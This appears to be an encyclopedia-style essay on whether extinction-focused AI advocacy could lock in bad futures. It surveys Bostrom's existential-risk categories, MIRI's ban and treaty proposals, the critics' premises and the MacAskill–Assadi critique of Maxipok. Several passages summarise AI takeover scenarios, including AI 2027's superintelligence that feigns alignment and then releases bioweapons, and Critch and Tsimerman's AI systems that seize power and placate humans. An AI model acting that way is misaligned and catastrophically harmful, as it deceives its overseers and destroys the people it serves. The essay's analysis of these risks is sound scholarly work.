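# Does extinction-focused AI advocacy risk locking in bad futures?

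## What the dispute is about: extinction, existential risk and lock-in

Extinction-focused advocacy is public argument and lobbying for restricting artificial intelligence, mainly on the grounds that it could kill everyone. Campaigners mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. They think nobody yet knows how to align such a system, that is, how to get it to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Critics object that people who treat survival as the only thing at stake may support, or provoke, measures that make a bad future permanent. Defenders answer that extinction is the one loss nobody can undo, that restraint can be narrow and temporary, and that an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to permanent domination.

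### Three bad futures

Much of the argument depends on three terms. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it, so extinction is one kind among several. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed for a very long time or for good. Three hypothetical cases show how the terms differ.

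| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Not in the usual sense, since no society remains |
| Everyone lives under a world dictatorship that nobody can remove | No | Yes, if it drastically limits what humanity can become | Yes |
| Everyone lives under a bad government that falls after 80 years | No | No, unless it leaves permanent damage | No |

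The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which is wider than extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent dictatorship falls under the second half of that definition, and Bostrom included cases like it on his list. One was a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt and then ends technological progress. Another was an intolerant world regime set up by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and can choose its goals. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

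The same reasoning applies to eighty years as to ten, but eighty years is long enough that most people who were adults at the start would die under the regime. For them the second and third cases are the same, and a person living in year forty could not tell which one she was in. Calling a dictatorship permanent is therefore a forecast, and people who agree on every present fact can still disagree about it. Even when a government falls, the peoples and languages it destroyed do not come back. Social scientists call this lasting influence of early events path dependence, and lock-in is the extreme case of it.

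Some critics reject the whole scale. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, attacks Bostrom's threshold because it leaves out genocide, which he classes as a "local terminal" risk. The chapter argues that perpetrators of genocide try to remake the human condition for good, so their crimes ought to meet his own test of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. The objection has force when the category is used to rank how much suffering matters. Bostrom said that endurable risks could be very serious, but he also described the worst disasters of history as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole.

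Lock-in and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A permanent end to slavery would be a lock-in that few people would regret. A dictatorship with a one per cent chance of ever falling is harder to classify. A good future is still possible, so humanity's potential arguably remains, but nearly all of the expected value is gone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys possible definitions and treats the choice between loss of potential and loss of expected value as one of several open questions. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a regime is an existential catastrophe even if they predict the same outcomes, because they define the term differently.

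### A definition wider than the campaign

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided existential risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and the later ruin of a civilisation that had started well. The third is the closest to a bad lock-in. He remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, and he called the other classes "of comparable seriousness". His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so it covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

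The dispute is partly about whether the advocacy matches the field's own definition of existential risk. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make AI safe, lists permanent global totalitarianism alongside extinction as an example in its entry *Existential risk*. Much of the public debate has dropped totalitarianism. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that philosophers include unrecoverable dystopias but that current discussion of AI is predominantly about extinction, and they proposed to understand the term mainly in that narrower sense. Bostrom had already noticed this narrowing in 2013 and tried to correct it.

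Campaigners can fairly reply that someone who warns of extinction and calls it "extinction" has not misused the term "existential risk", and that nobody has to campaign against every danger at once. That reply is weaker if, as the critics claim, the remedy for one danger might increase the other.

The line between the categories is also hard to draw for AI, because the same engineering failure could end in either. Bostrom's 2002 list puts a badly programmed superintelligence under sudden extinction. Two sections later, under futures that realise only a narrow part of what is possible, it lists a flawed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its faulty goals.

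### What the advocates ask for

The campaign's best-known document is a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, had signed the statement along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They named no policy, so both people who wanted a ban and people who were building the technology could sign.

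In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes this thesis in full. Yudkowsky and Soares are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for two decades. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shut AI down, and he called anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

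An online supplement to the book fills in the demands. It would become illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, the specialised chips that many AI companies were using in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* that this would hamper some interesting projects, but they point out that nine such chips cost at least $270,000 and that a limit set too high "means everyone dies". They want a research ban as well, because better algorithms could let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Under *Article VIII* of the supplement's draft treaty, restricted research would include:

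- methods that make frontier models more capable or more efficient
- ways of training on consumer hardware
- AI paradigms beyond machine learning
- the design of better AI chips

The notes to *Article IX* float the idea of extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that signatories may have to use military force against a state determined to press ahead, and that saving the human race would justify even a wider war if that state escalated. They cite the history of nuclear weapons as an encouraging precedent and say that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* they deny that a ban would do so. They argue that it would bind governments too, and that it need not intrude on ordinary life more than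 nuclear controls do if the world acts while AI still needs huge numbers of chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), governance researchers at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and monitor those above 10^22. By their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is below what existing models had already used. The ban would last until developers could proceed safely, "potentially decades". The researchers concede that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think this risk is smaller than on the current trajectory.

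In 2026 the warnings spread well beyond this circle. On 8 September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligent AI. In the same week Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Reuters (2026) reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* that politicians of both parties in Washington responded with calls for action, and one Republican asked for a special session of the House. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

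By the end of the year, the demand for a ban had well-known supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI threatened the existence of the human race. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he planned to reintroduce a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems until safety rules were in place. In the same speech he also spoke about jobs, privacy and democratic institutions. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from the same outlet, reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. That is a worry about control, and it could come true without anyone dying. The critics' description fits the book's thesis better than it fits the views of everyone who now repeats part of the warning.

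### The critics' argument

No single critic has to hold all of it, but the case against extinction-focused advocacy comes down to four premises:

1. The advocacy recognises only extinction and its avoidance.
2. The measures it recommends, or the reactions it provokes, tend to become permanent.
3. The resulting future would be bad enough to weigh against the extinction risk removed.
4. Another strategy would do better on both counts.

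The argument could hold without premise 1, because a campaign might describe tyranny in full and still recommend something that led to it. Premise 1 explains how intelligent and well-meaning people could miss or discount the danger.

Premise 3 depends on how much extra risk of dictatorship is worth accepting for a lower risk of extinction. Suppose that a moratorium, meaning an enforced halt to building more capable AI, lowers the probability of extinction by *e* and raises the probability of a permanent dictatorship by *d*. Let *s* be the share of the future's value that the dictatorship would destroy. Considering only these two effects, the moratorium is worth having if *e* > *s* × *d*. As an invented example, suppose extinction risk falls by 5 percentage points and the risk of dictatorship rises by 8. If the dictatorship would destroy half of the future's value, the added risk is equivalent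 to 4 points of extinction risk, so the moratorium is worth having. If it would destroy nine tenths, the added risk is equivalent to 7.2 points, so the moratorium is not worth having. If the future under the dictatorship would be worse than no future at all, *s* is above 1. Bostrom in effect puts *s* close to 1 when he calls the other classes comparable to extinction.

Scher and colleagues seem to rank extreme concentrations of power below the loss of control to AI. They list such concentrations, which AI surveillance and police-state oppression might bring about, among catastrophes that humanity "can probably survive", and they call the loss of control greater and more irreversible. But a catastrophe that humanity survives can still be existential in Bostrom's sense. People can survive under a dictatorship indefinitely, and his definition depends on whether they ever escape it.

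Without premise 4, the critics have identified a drawback of the advocacy but no reason to abandon it. MIRI's researchers resist this premise most firmly. They consider licensing, a joint global project, strengthening defences, and racing ahead while slowing rivals, and they reject all of these because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, a strategy that permits one to be built fails to prevent extinction, however well it guards against lock-in.

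### Who holds which premise

Philosophers of the long-term future care most about premises 1 and 3. They generally take extinction seriously, but argue that a surviving civilisation could still lose almost everything worth having. They can describe this outcome using Bostrom's framework, though the framework does not show how likely it is. In 2002, Bostrom thought humanity was much more likely to go extinct in a sudden disaster than to survive with its development permanently thwarted.

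Civil libertarians start from premise 2. Their objection to a system that tracks who owns computing hardware and what research people do doesn't depend on a theory of the far future, and they expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes this charge but makes a concession that helps them a little. Under the plan it defends, nobody would lose a laptop or a phone, but regulators might have to cap production of consumer hardware or require redesigned chips if production grew to about twice its present level. Production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

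For technology optimists, the bad future is mainly one of loss, in which a permanent ban keeps cures and wealth out of reach. This is a version of premise 3 that doesn't involve a dictator. An extreme version appears in a 2002 aside by Bostrom, who wrote that if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a delay of that length. Bostrom left open whether to define "desirable" that way.

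Critics of corporate power tend to doubt that the extinction risk is large. This makes premise 3 easy for them to accept, because if a campaign removes almost no risk, even a modest lasting harm outweighs the benefit. They focus on the second half of premise 2, the reactions that warnings provoke. In a Prospect essay on the alarm of September 2026, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the only experts, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, says that when we regulate for a "future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Swoboda and colleagues examined an earlier form of this complaint. They found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the surge in AI investment, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation.

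These groups disagree about premise 4 because they prefer different strategies. A libertarian would prefer lighter controls, while many optimists would build faster. Stilgoe wants governments to regulate the AI that already exists. A philosopher who fears both extinction and tyranny may want strong limits on AI and on whoever enforces them, and would consider the optimists' plan more dangerous than the treaty.

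## Whether the warnings describe any future besides extinction

The critics' first premise is that extinction-focused advocates recognise only two outcomes, extinction and its avoidance. This is partly a claim about what advocates have written, which anyone can check. Five documents cover most of the range of these warnings, from a single sentence to a book with a draft treaty attached.

### What the advocates wrote

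The shortest warning is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Its signatories named extinction but no other permanent loss and no good future, which is unsurprising because hundreds of people had to agree on a single sentence.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, had far more room and still kept to one subject. Andrew Critch researches AI at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto. They wanted to answer a question that people often ask when they hear that AI could kill everyone: "But how?" By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort the ways AI could bring it about by who, if anyone, intended to kill:

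- nobody, because the deaths are a side effect of industrial progress
- a state
- an institution, such as a company
- an individual or a small group
- an AI system

They say that they offer no solutions and leave out other ethical problems with AI, adding that this omission "is not an appraisal of their significance". They also say they spend little time on how good AI could be because they expect AI companies to advertise that thoroughly.

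Critch and Tsimerman's stories include other bad futures, but only as stages on the way to extinction. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots win legal rights, take over the workforce and outnumber human voters, and people become a poor minority with almost no political weight. Machines then cover the farmland with solar panels, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story where AI systems intend to kill, two of them win a global war with the help of human allies and rule the survivors, whose lives are pleasant and full of entertainment. Many survivors fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them. Later the rulers build an economy that doesn't need people and use them as raw material. If the second story stopped before that economy was built and nothing changed afterwards, it would describe a lock-in with the survivors still alive and fairly content. Critch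 and Tsimerman don't say how bad that would be.

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also concerns a single outcome. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse them of offering "a stark binary choice" between alignment and total extinction, with no room for muddling through. The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize and begin by noting that people tell them their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their description of the book is about half right, because its thesis covers only what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares say much less about futures in which nobody builds one, or somebody builds one much later and knows how.

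Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have a future of that second kind in mind. Barnett and colleagues note that at one point they favour enhancing human intelligence, and Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after that enhancement. Yudkowsky has said that our species has no other bet if it is ever to colonise the galaxies. He and Soares also write in the online supplement that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough, presumably meaning enough time to prepare for what comes afterwards.

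Human tyranny appears in the supplement mostly as an objection to answer, in the passage on whether a ban would give governments too much power. The book's view of engineering helps explain why. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and almost certain to differ from ours however developers train it. If they are right, a would-be dictator who builds a superintelligence to rule the world cannot make it obey and dies with everyone else. They leave out AI-backed tyranny because they expect alignment to fail, so anyone who thinks alignment might succeed still has to consider that risk.

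In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The statement opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools could bring. Its reasons for a ban include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, and, listed last, extinction.

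*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, is a story rather than a petition, but it has probably shaped how many people imagine the danger. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes its "race" ending at length. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until people think they have solved alignment, gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and then releases biological weapons in major cities. Critch and Tsimerman mention that the forecast also has a branch point, after which extinction may or may not follow. In the other ending, people slow down and keep control of their AI, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

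| Document | Extinction | Other lasting losses | Good futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | The only outcome | None | None |
| Critch and Tsimerman | The whole subject | Stages on the way to extinction | Mostly left to AI companies to describe |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, with supplement | The thesis | Mainly an objection to answer | Hints of a later, safer superintelligence |
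| Statement of October 2025 | Last in a list of worries | Lost freedom, control and economic usefulness | Health and prosperity from AI tools |
| *AI 2027* | One of two endings | Power in very few hands | Cures and an end to poverty |

### The charge at its strongest

Two hypothetical treaties illustrate the complaint about a binary choice. Suppose each cuts the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. The first expires after twenty years unless national legislatures renew it, while the second creates an inspectorate that nobody can ever dissolve. Someone who asks only whether everyone dies has no reason to prefer the first, and would choose the second if it cut the risk by 5.1 points instead. This person has, perhaps without noticing, set *s*, the share of value lost under a permanent dictatorship, to zero in the previous section's inequality.

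Describing a paradise alongside extinction doesn't help much. It gives people two outcomes to compare instead of one, but leaves out everything in between, which includes a good part of what they might actually get. For example, Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, reports that the writer Émile Torres defended people who worry about runaway AI as optimists, since they believe that if we survive, our descendants could colonise the universe and eliminate all disease.

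A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached a similar criticism by way of numbers. The reviewer thinks everyone dies or loses control only if five things all go wrong, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

- people build superintelligent agents: 90 per cent
- ordinary training fails to align them: 30 per cent
- more sophisticated methods also fail: 30 per cent
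- no alarming near miss leads people to shut the systems down: 40 per cent
- the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80 per cent

Multiplied together, these come to about 2.6 per cent. The reviewer puts the chance of AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8 per cent, but still thinks most of the expected loss of value comes from futures where people survive and the world turns out far worse than it could have been. On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares leave readers with the wrong strategy, because people who feel sure of doom will push for a ban and regard everything else as futile. The review quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the existential risk from an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent and wants efforts to reduce it to avoid worsening other dangers, such as a coup by a small group of humans.

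How much the neglect of mediocre futures matters depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose, for illustration, that futures in which people survive are worth on average 30 per cent of the best one. If the extinction risk is 2.6 per cent, removing it entirely would gain about 0.8 points out of 100, while raising every surviving future to the best would gain 68. If the risk is 95 per cent, removing it would gain 28.5 points and improving the surviving futures would gain 3.5. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore care a great deal about mediocre futures and still hardly mention them, because they expect people to survive in almost no future where somebody builds superintelligence. These figures are upper limits, and they don't show how much of either gain anyone could achieve with a year of work or a billion dollars.

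### Pinker's quarrel is mostly about probability

People sometimes count Steven Pinker among the critics described here, and his dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of the most public arguments about doom in 2026. It bears only slightly on the first premise. In September, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes our bodies as raw material. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case requires only the expectation that AI will keep getting more intelligent and will at some point surpass us. Pinker's long November essay on the same question opens with the mass killing in *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three.

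*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical digest of Alexander's and Pinker's pieces, written in Ayn Rand's voice. By its account, both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it, but they disagree about what sort of thing AI is. Pinker dismisses Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points" and thinks the machines' dependence on chips and electricity that people supply protects us. None of this is a complaint that Alexander has forgotten about dictatorship, but it could help the critics indirectly, since a low probability of extinction makes every side effect of preventing it look worse. The subtitle of Pinker's essay distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", and a person can want AI safety without believing in AI doom.

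In the digest, Robbins has Alexander seeing two futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. This is a parodist's paraphrase, and it is hard to reconcile with the remark that both men oppose a ban. If the paraphrase is fair, though, Alexander has openly described a lock-in as what survival would require if the research fails.

### What the advocates can answer

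The simplest answer from those who issue the warnings is that a warning need not include a plan for what comes after. An engineer who reports that a bridge is about to collapse doesn't also have to give the town a transport plan. This answer works for the 2023 signatories, and for Critch and Tsimerman, who told readers what they were leaving out. It works less well for Yudkowsky and Soares, who did publish a plan. Their draft treaty articles on chips, research and enforcement begin to describe the world people would live in, perhaps for decades, if extinction were avoided, and readers can reasonably ask what life there would be like.

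Saying nothing about good futures also has a drawback. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* argues that people can discuss the end of humanity while barely imagining anything, because they hear about loss of control to an AI in terms of probabilities and alignment failures. Those who want to speed up AI offer a much richer picture, with cured diseases, abundance and an escape from Earth. Critch and Tsimerman knowingly leave it to the companies to describe the benefits. If other campaigners do the same, the public will get its idea of a good outcome mainly from companies that are selling AI.

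The advocates can also say that people who disagree about what is good can still agree that they don't want to die. The October 2025 signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They seem unlikely to agree on an ideal society, so a campaign that had to describe one first would lose at least one of them. That is a good reason to say little about utopia, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about other disasters, because Bannon and Rice signed beneath a list that included loss of freedom and loss of control. Hardly anyone wants to live under a dictatorship that nobody can remove. People would agree less about harder cases, such as a permanently secular world order, which some religious believers would call a catastrophe and others might call progress.

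A related argument is that rival governments can strike a deal to avoid extinction, because both rate it the worst outcome, even though they can't agree on who dominates, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each of two rivals values a world it dominates at 100, a world the other dominates at 20, a world in which both hold back at 60, and extinction at 0. If each has an even chance of winning a race, a perfectly safe race is worth 60 to each of them, the same as holding back, so even a small risk of extinction makes holding back the better choice for both. A government that gives itself a 70 per cent chance of winning values a safe race at 76, so it will hold back only if it puts the risk of extinction above about 21 per cent.

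The numbers are invented, but they show why a campaigner might talk almost entirely about extinction. A treaty of this kind depends on governments believing the warning, especially the one that expects to win. Warning both governments about lock-in would achieve less, since each may think of lock-in as a victory for the other.

Enforcing the treaty, however, raises questions about values again. Two governments that agree nobody should die can still deadlock for years over who inspects whom. Critch and Tsimerman concede that every way of preventing omnicide requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, whether in one place or spread across many. They also think most solutions involve a balance between security and liberty, but they leave who should hold that power outside the scope of their paper.

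### Belief, talk and policy

Critics tend to conflate three accusations: that the advocates believe only extinction matters, that they talk only about extinction, and that their policies account only for extinction. The texts support some of these much more strongly than others.

There is almost no evidence for the accusation about belief. Critch and Tsimerman explicitly deny that it applies to them. MIRI's researchers list extreme concentrations of power among the catastrophes they fear, and another governance paper from the same institute lists lock-in among the harms to avoid. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with Cambridge, is gloomy about humanity's long-term prospects, but his worry about AI is that it could worsen mass surveillance and inequality, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz devotes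 a regular part of his newsletter to people who worry about AI killing everyone. Yet he wrote in *AI #196* that if we cannot avoid handing power to advanced AI without doing something even worse, perhaps we should not build it, an objection that would apply even if everyone survived the handover.

Only some of the warnings are limited to extinction. The 2023 statement is, as are the book's title and main thesis, and the taxonomy nearly is, by its stated scope. The October 2025 signatories went beyond extinction, as did Alexandr Wang, who told the industry in November 2026 to aim for a future in which, as Common Dreams quotes him, "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". But the gap the critics saw was real. In *AI #197*, Zvi was glad that people were "at long last" discussing what they would do with a superintelligence that was actually aligned, and had stopped dodging the question.

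The accusation about policy matters most for the critics' argument, but it is wrong as they usually put it. Scher and colleagues weighed the authoritarian risk of their own agreement, so critics can dispute their judgement but cannot call it an oversight. A narrower version, about how a ban ends, does hold up. In the MIRI proposal, the ban lasts until developers could proceed safely, and a dictator whose developers could do so would meet that condition. The October 2025 signatories set two conditions, a broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The second tests something other than safety, because it would allow people to refuse a superintelligence that was perfectly safe and served only its owners. It is a weak protection, since a government that controls the media can manufacture public support, and it falls well short of what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of society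 from which good futures can be reached without choosing one in advance.

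## Whether avoiding extinction should come before everything else

A campaigner who ranks survival above every other aim can appeal to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom had put the idea more strongly in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, where he wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and judge a gamble by its average payoff. The future could hold so many people that, for these utilitarians, even a slightly better chance of reaching it outweighs almost anything else they could do.

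In 2013 Bostrom was more careful and called Maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". Someone who followed the rule faithfully would guard against permanent tyranny as well as extinction, but would ignore permanent losses too small to count as drastic. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that such losses can matter enough to make the rule harmful.

### A world government that costs 5 per cent

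MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Countries could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero by forming a strong world government. But the government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. A loss of 5 per cent isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok implies that countries should form the government.

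Suppose survival is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it, and the government would raise the chance of survival from 99 per cent to 100 per cent. Forming it would then lower the expected value of the future from 99 to 95. MacAskill and Assadi split a change like this into two parts. The existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of survival without the change, which here is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The trajectory impact is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the change in the value of survival, which here is 1 × −5, a loss of 5. Someone who follows Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

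The same comparison works for any measure that buys safety at the price of a worse future. Let *r* be the risk of extinction without the measure and *q* the risk with it. Let *L* be the fraction of the value of survival that the measure costs, and count survival without the measure as 1. The expected value is then 1 − *r* without the measure and (1 − *q*)(1 − *L*) with it, so the measure is worth taking only if

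(1 − *q*)(1 − *L*) > 1 − *r*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* and rearranging gives the limit on the loss:

*L* < 1 − (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*)

| Extinction risk without the measure | Extinction risk with it | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | about 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 80% |

People with different estimates of the risk can therefore support opposite policies even if they agree about everything else, including how oppressive a treaty would be. The blogger who put the risk from the book's scenario at 2.6 per cent should accept a permanent loss of at most 2.6 per cent of what makes survival valuable in return for eliminating that risk. Someone who thinks a treaty would reduce the risk from 90 to 50 per cent could accept a permanent loss of three quarters of that value.

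How much of the future's value is worth giving up to reduce the risk of extinction also depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Cutting the risk from 6 per cent to 1 justifies losing up to about 5 per cent of that value. Cutting it from 95 per cent to 90 is also a 5-point reduction, but it justifies losing up to 50 per cent, because it doubles the chance that anyone survives.

*L* is an expected loss, so if a measure brings a 10 per cent chance of a permanent regime that would destroy half the value of survival, *L* is 5 per cent. This makes the test the same as the earlier inequality comparing extinction risk with the risk of dictatorship. If a measure really is temporary, its *L* may be close to zero, though critics doubt that emergency controls end when they are supposed to.

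The risk estimates are also disputed. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, also published a short version called *Against Maxipok*. A reader commenting on the short version complained that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI, while others want to press on and solve alignment before somebody worse builds a badly aligned system. If pressing on were safer, a moratorium would make *q* higher than *r*, and it would not be worth even a small loss of value.

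The test assumes that extinction has a value of zero and that survival is never worse than that. If the futures expected without the measure were on average worse than extinction, lowering the risk would do harm and the inequality would reverse. Setting extinction at zero also counts the deaths of everyone now alive only as the loss of a future. People who care mainly about those deaths would accept a larger *L*.

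Zero may also be the wrong figure because something else could take our place. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates a better-than-even chance that nonhuman life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only humans died out, and roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. A pandemic that killed every human would then destroy less of the future's value than the test assumes. An AI that killed everyone could be worse than assumed, because it might spread through space and take resources that aliens would have put to good use.

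### Whether the future is all or nothing

The world-government example works only if a loss of 5 per cent is possible. Dichotomy is the assumption that such a loss is never or hardly ever possible. MacAskill and Assadi define it as the claim that the value human-originating life adds to the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", meaning that futures cluster near zero or near some high value, with little in between. In the test, *L* would then always be close to 0 or close to 1. A world government would either leave the future about as good as before or ruin it, and if it ruined the future, Maxipok would already count against it.

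Bostrom saw that his concept depended on something like this. He wrote that the concept works best when nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less well when they vary continuously between the two.

MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for Dichotomy, even though the possibility of a single permanent dictator seems enough to refute it. Such a dictator might want anything from the best possible society to the worst.

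**Societies might converge on the good.** Bostrom mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1 per cent of possible value would eventually reach perhaps 90 per cent.

One reason to expect this is that people run out of things they want for themselves. Suppose a woman's satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on herself is the natural logarithm of *x*, and she gets a thousandth of a unit of satisfaction from each dollar she gives to moral causes. She would spend her first $1,000 on herself and give away the rest. With $1 million, she would give 99.9 per cent of it to moral causes, even though she cares about them only slightly. In a very rich future, almost everyone might behave like her.

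MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no such limit. A person might want to live for as long as possible or to collect star systems. People who do spend their wealth on morality may also be wrong about it and build endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. A believer in convergence could reply that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have reason to pool their evidence and will probably end up agreeing. That seems plausible, but it helps only if such people end up in charge.

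**Goodness might have a low ceiling.** MacAskill and Assadi write the value of an outcome as *V* = *f*(*W*), where *W* is everyone's wellbeing added together and *f* is a function that always rises but never passes an upper limit. One example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which gives a value of 0.995 when *W* is 3. Making the population ten times larger could then add only about 0.5% more value. If most futures in which humanity survives are on this flat part of the curve, they are about equally good, and extinction is almost the only thing to worry about.

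Common sense gives this some support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Their intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

However, this argument works only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the present world doesn't. Suffering poses a greater difficulty. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so even if goodness has a ceiling, there appears to be no limit to how bad a future can be. Futures could then range from slightly bad to appalling, and Dichotomy would fail.

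Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If one common-sense utopia is near the ceiling on value, then a future that used every star system to produce suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as that utopia is good. Anyone who gave this future more than a one in 10^22 chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad on average. A low ceiling would then support promoting extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

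**The best uses of resources might be far better than all the others.** MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. Suppose valorium is at least a thousand times better than the other valuable things a civilisation is likely to make. Then even a pleasant society that doesn't make it achieves only a tiny fraction of the value it could have.

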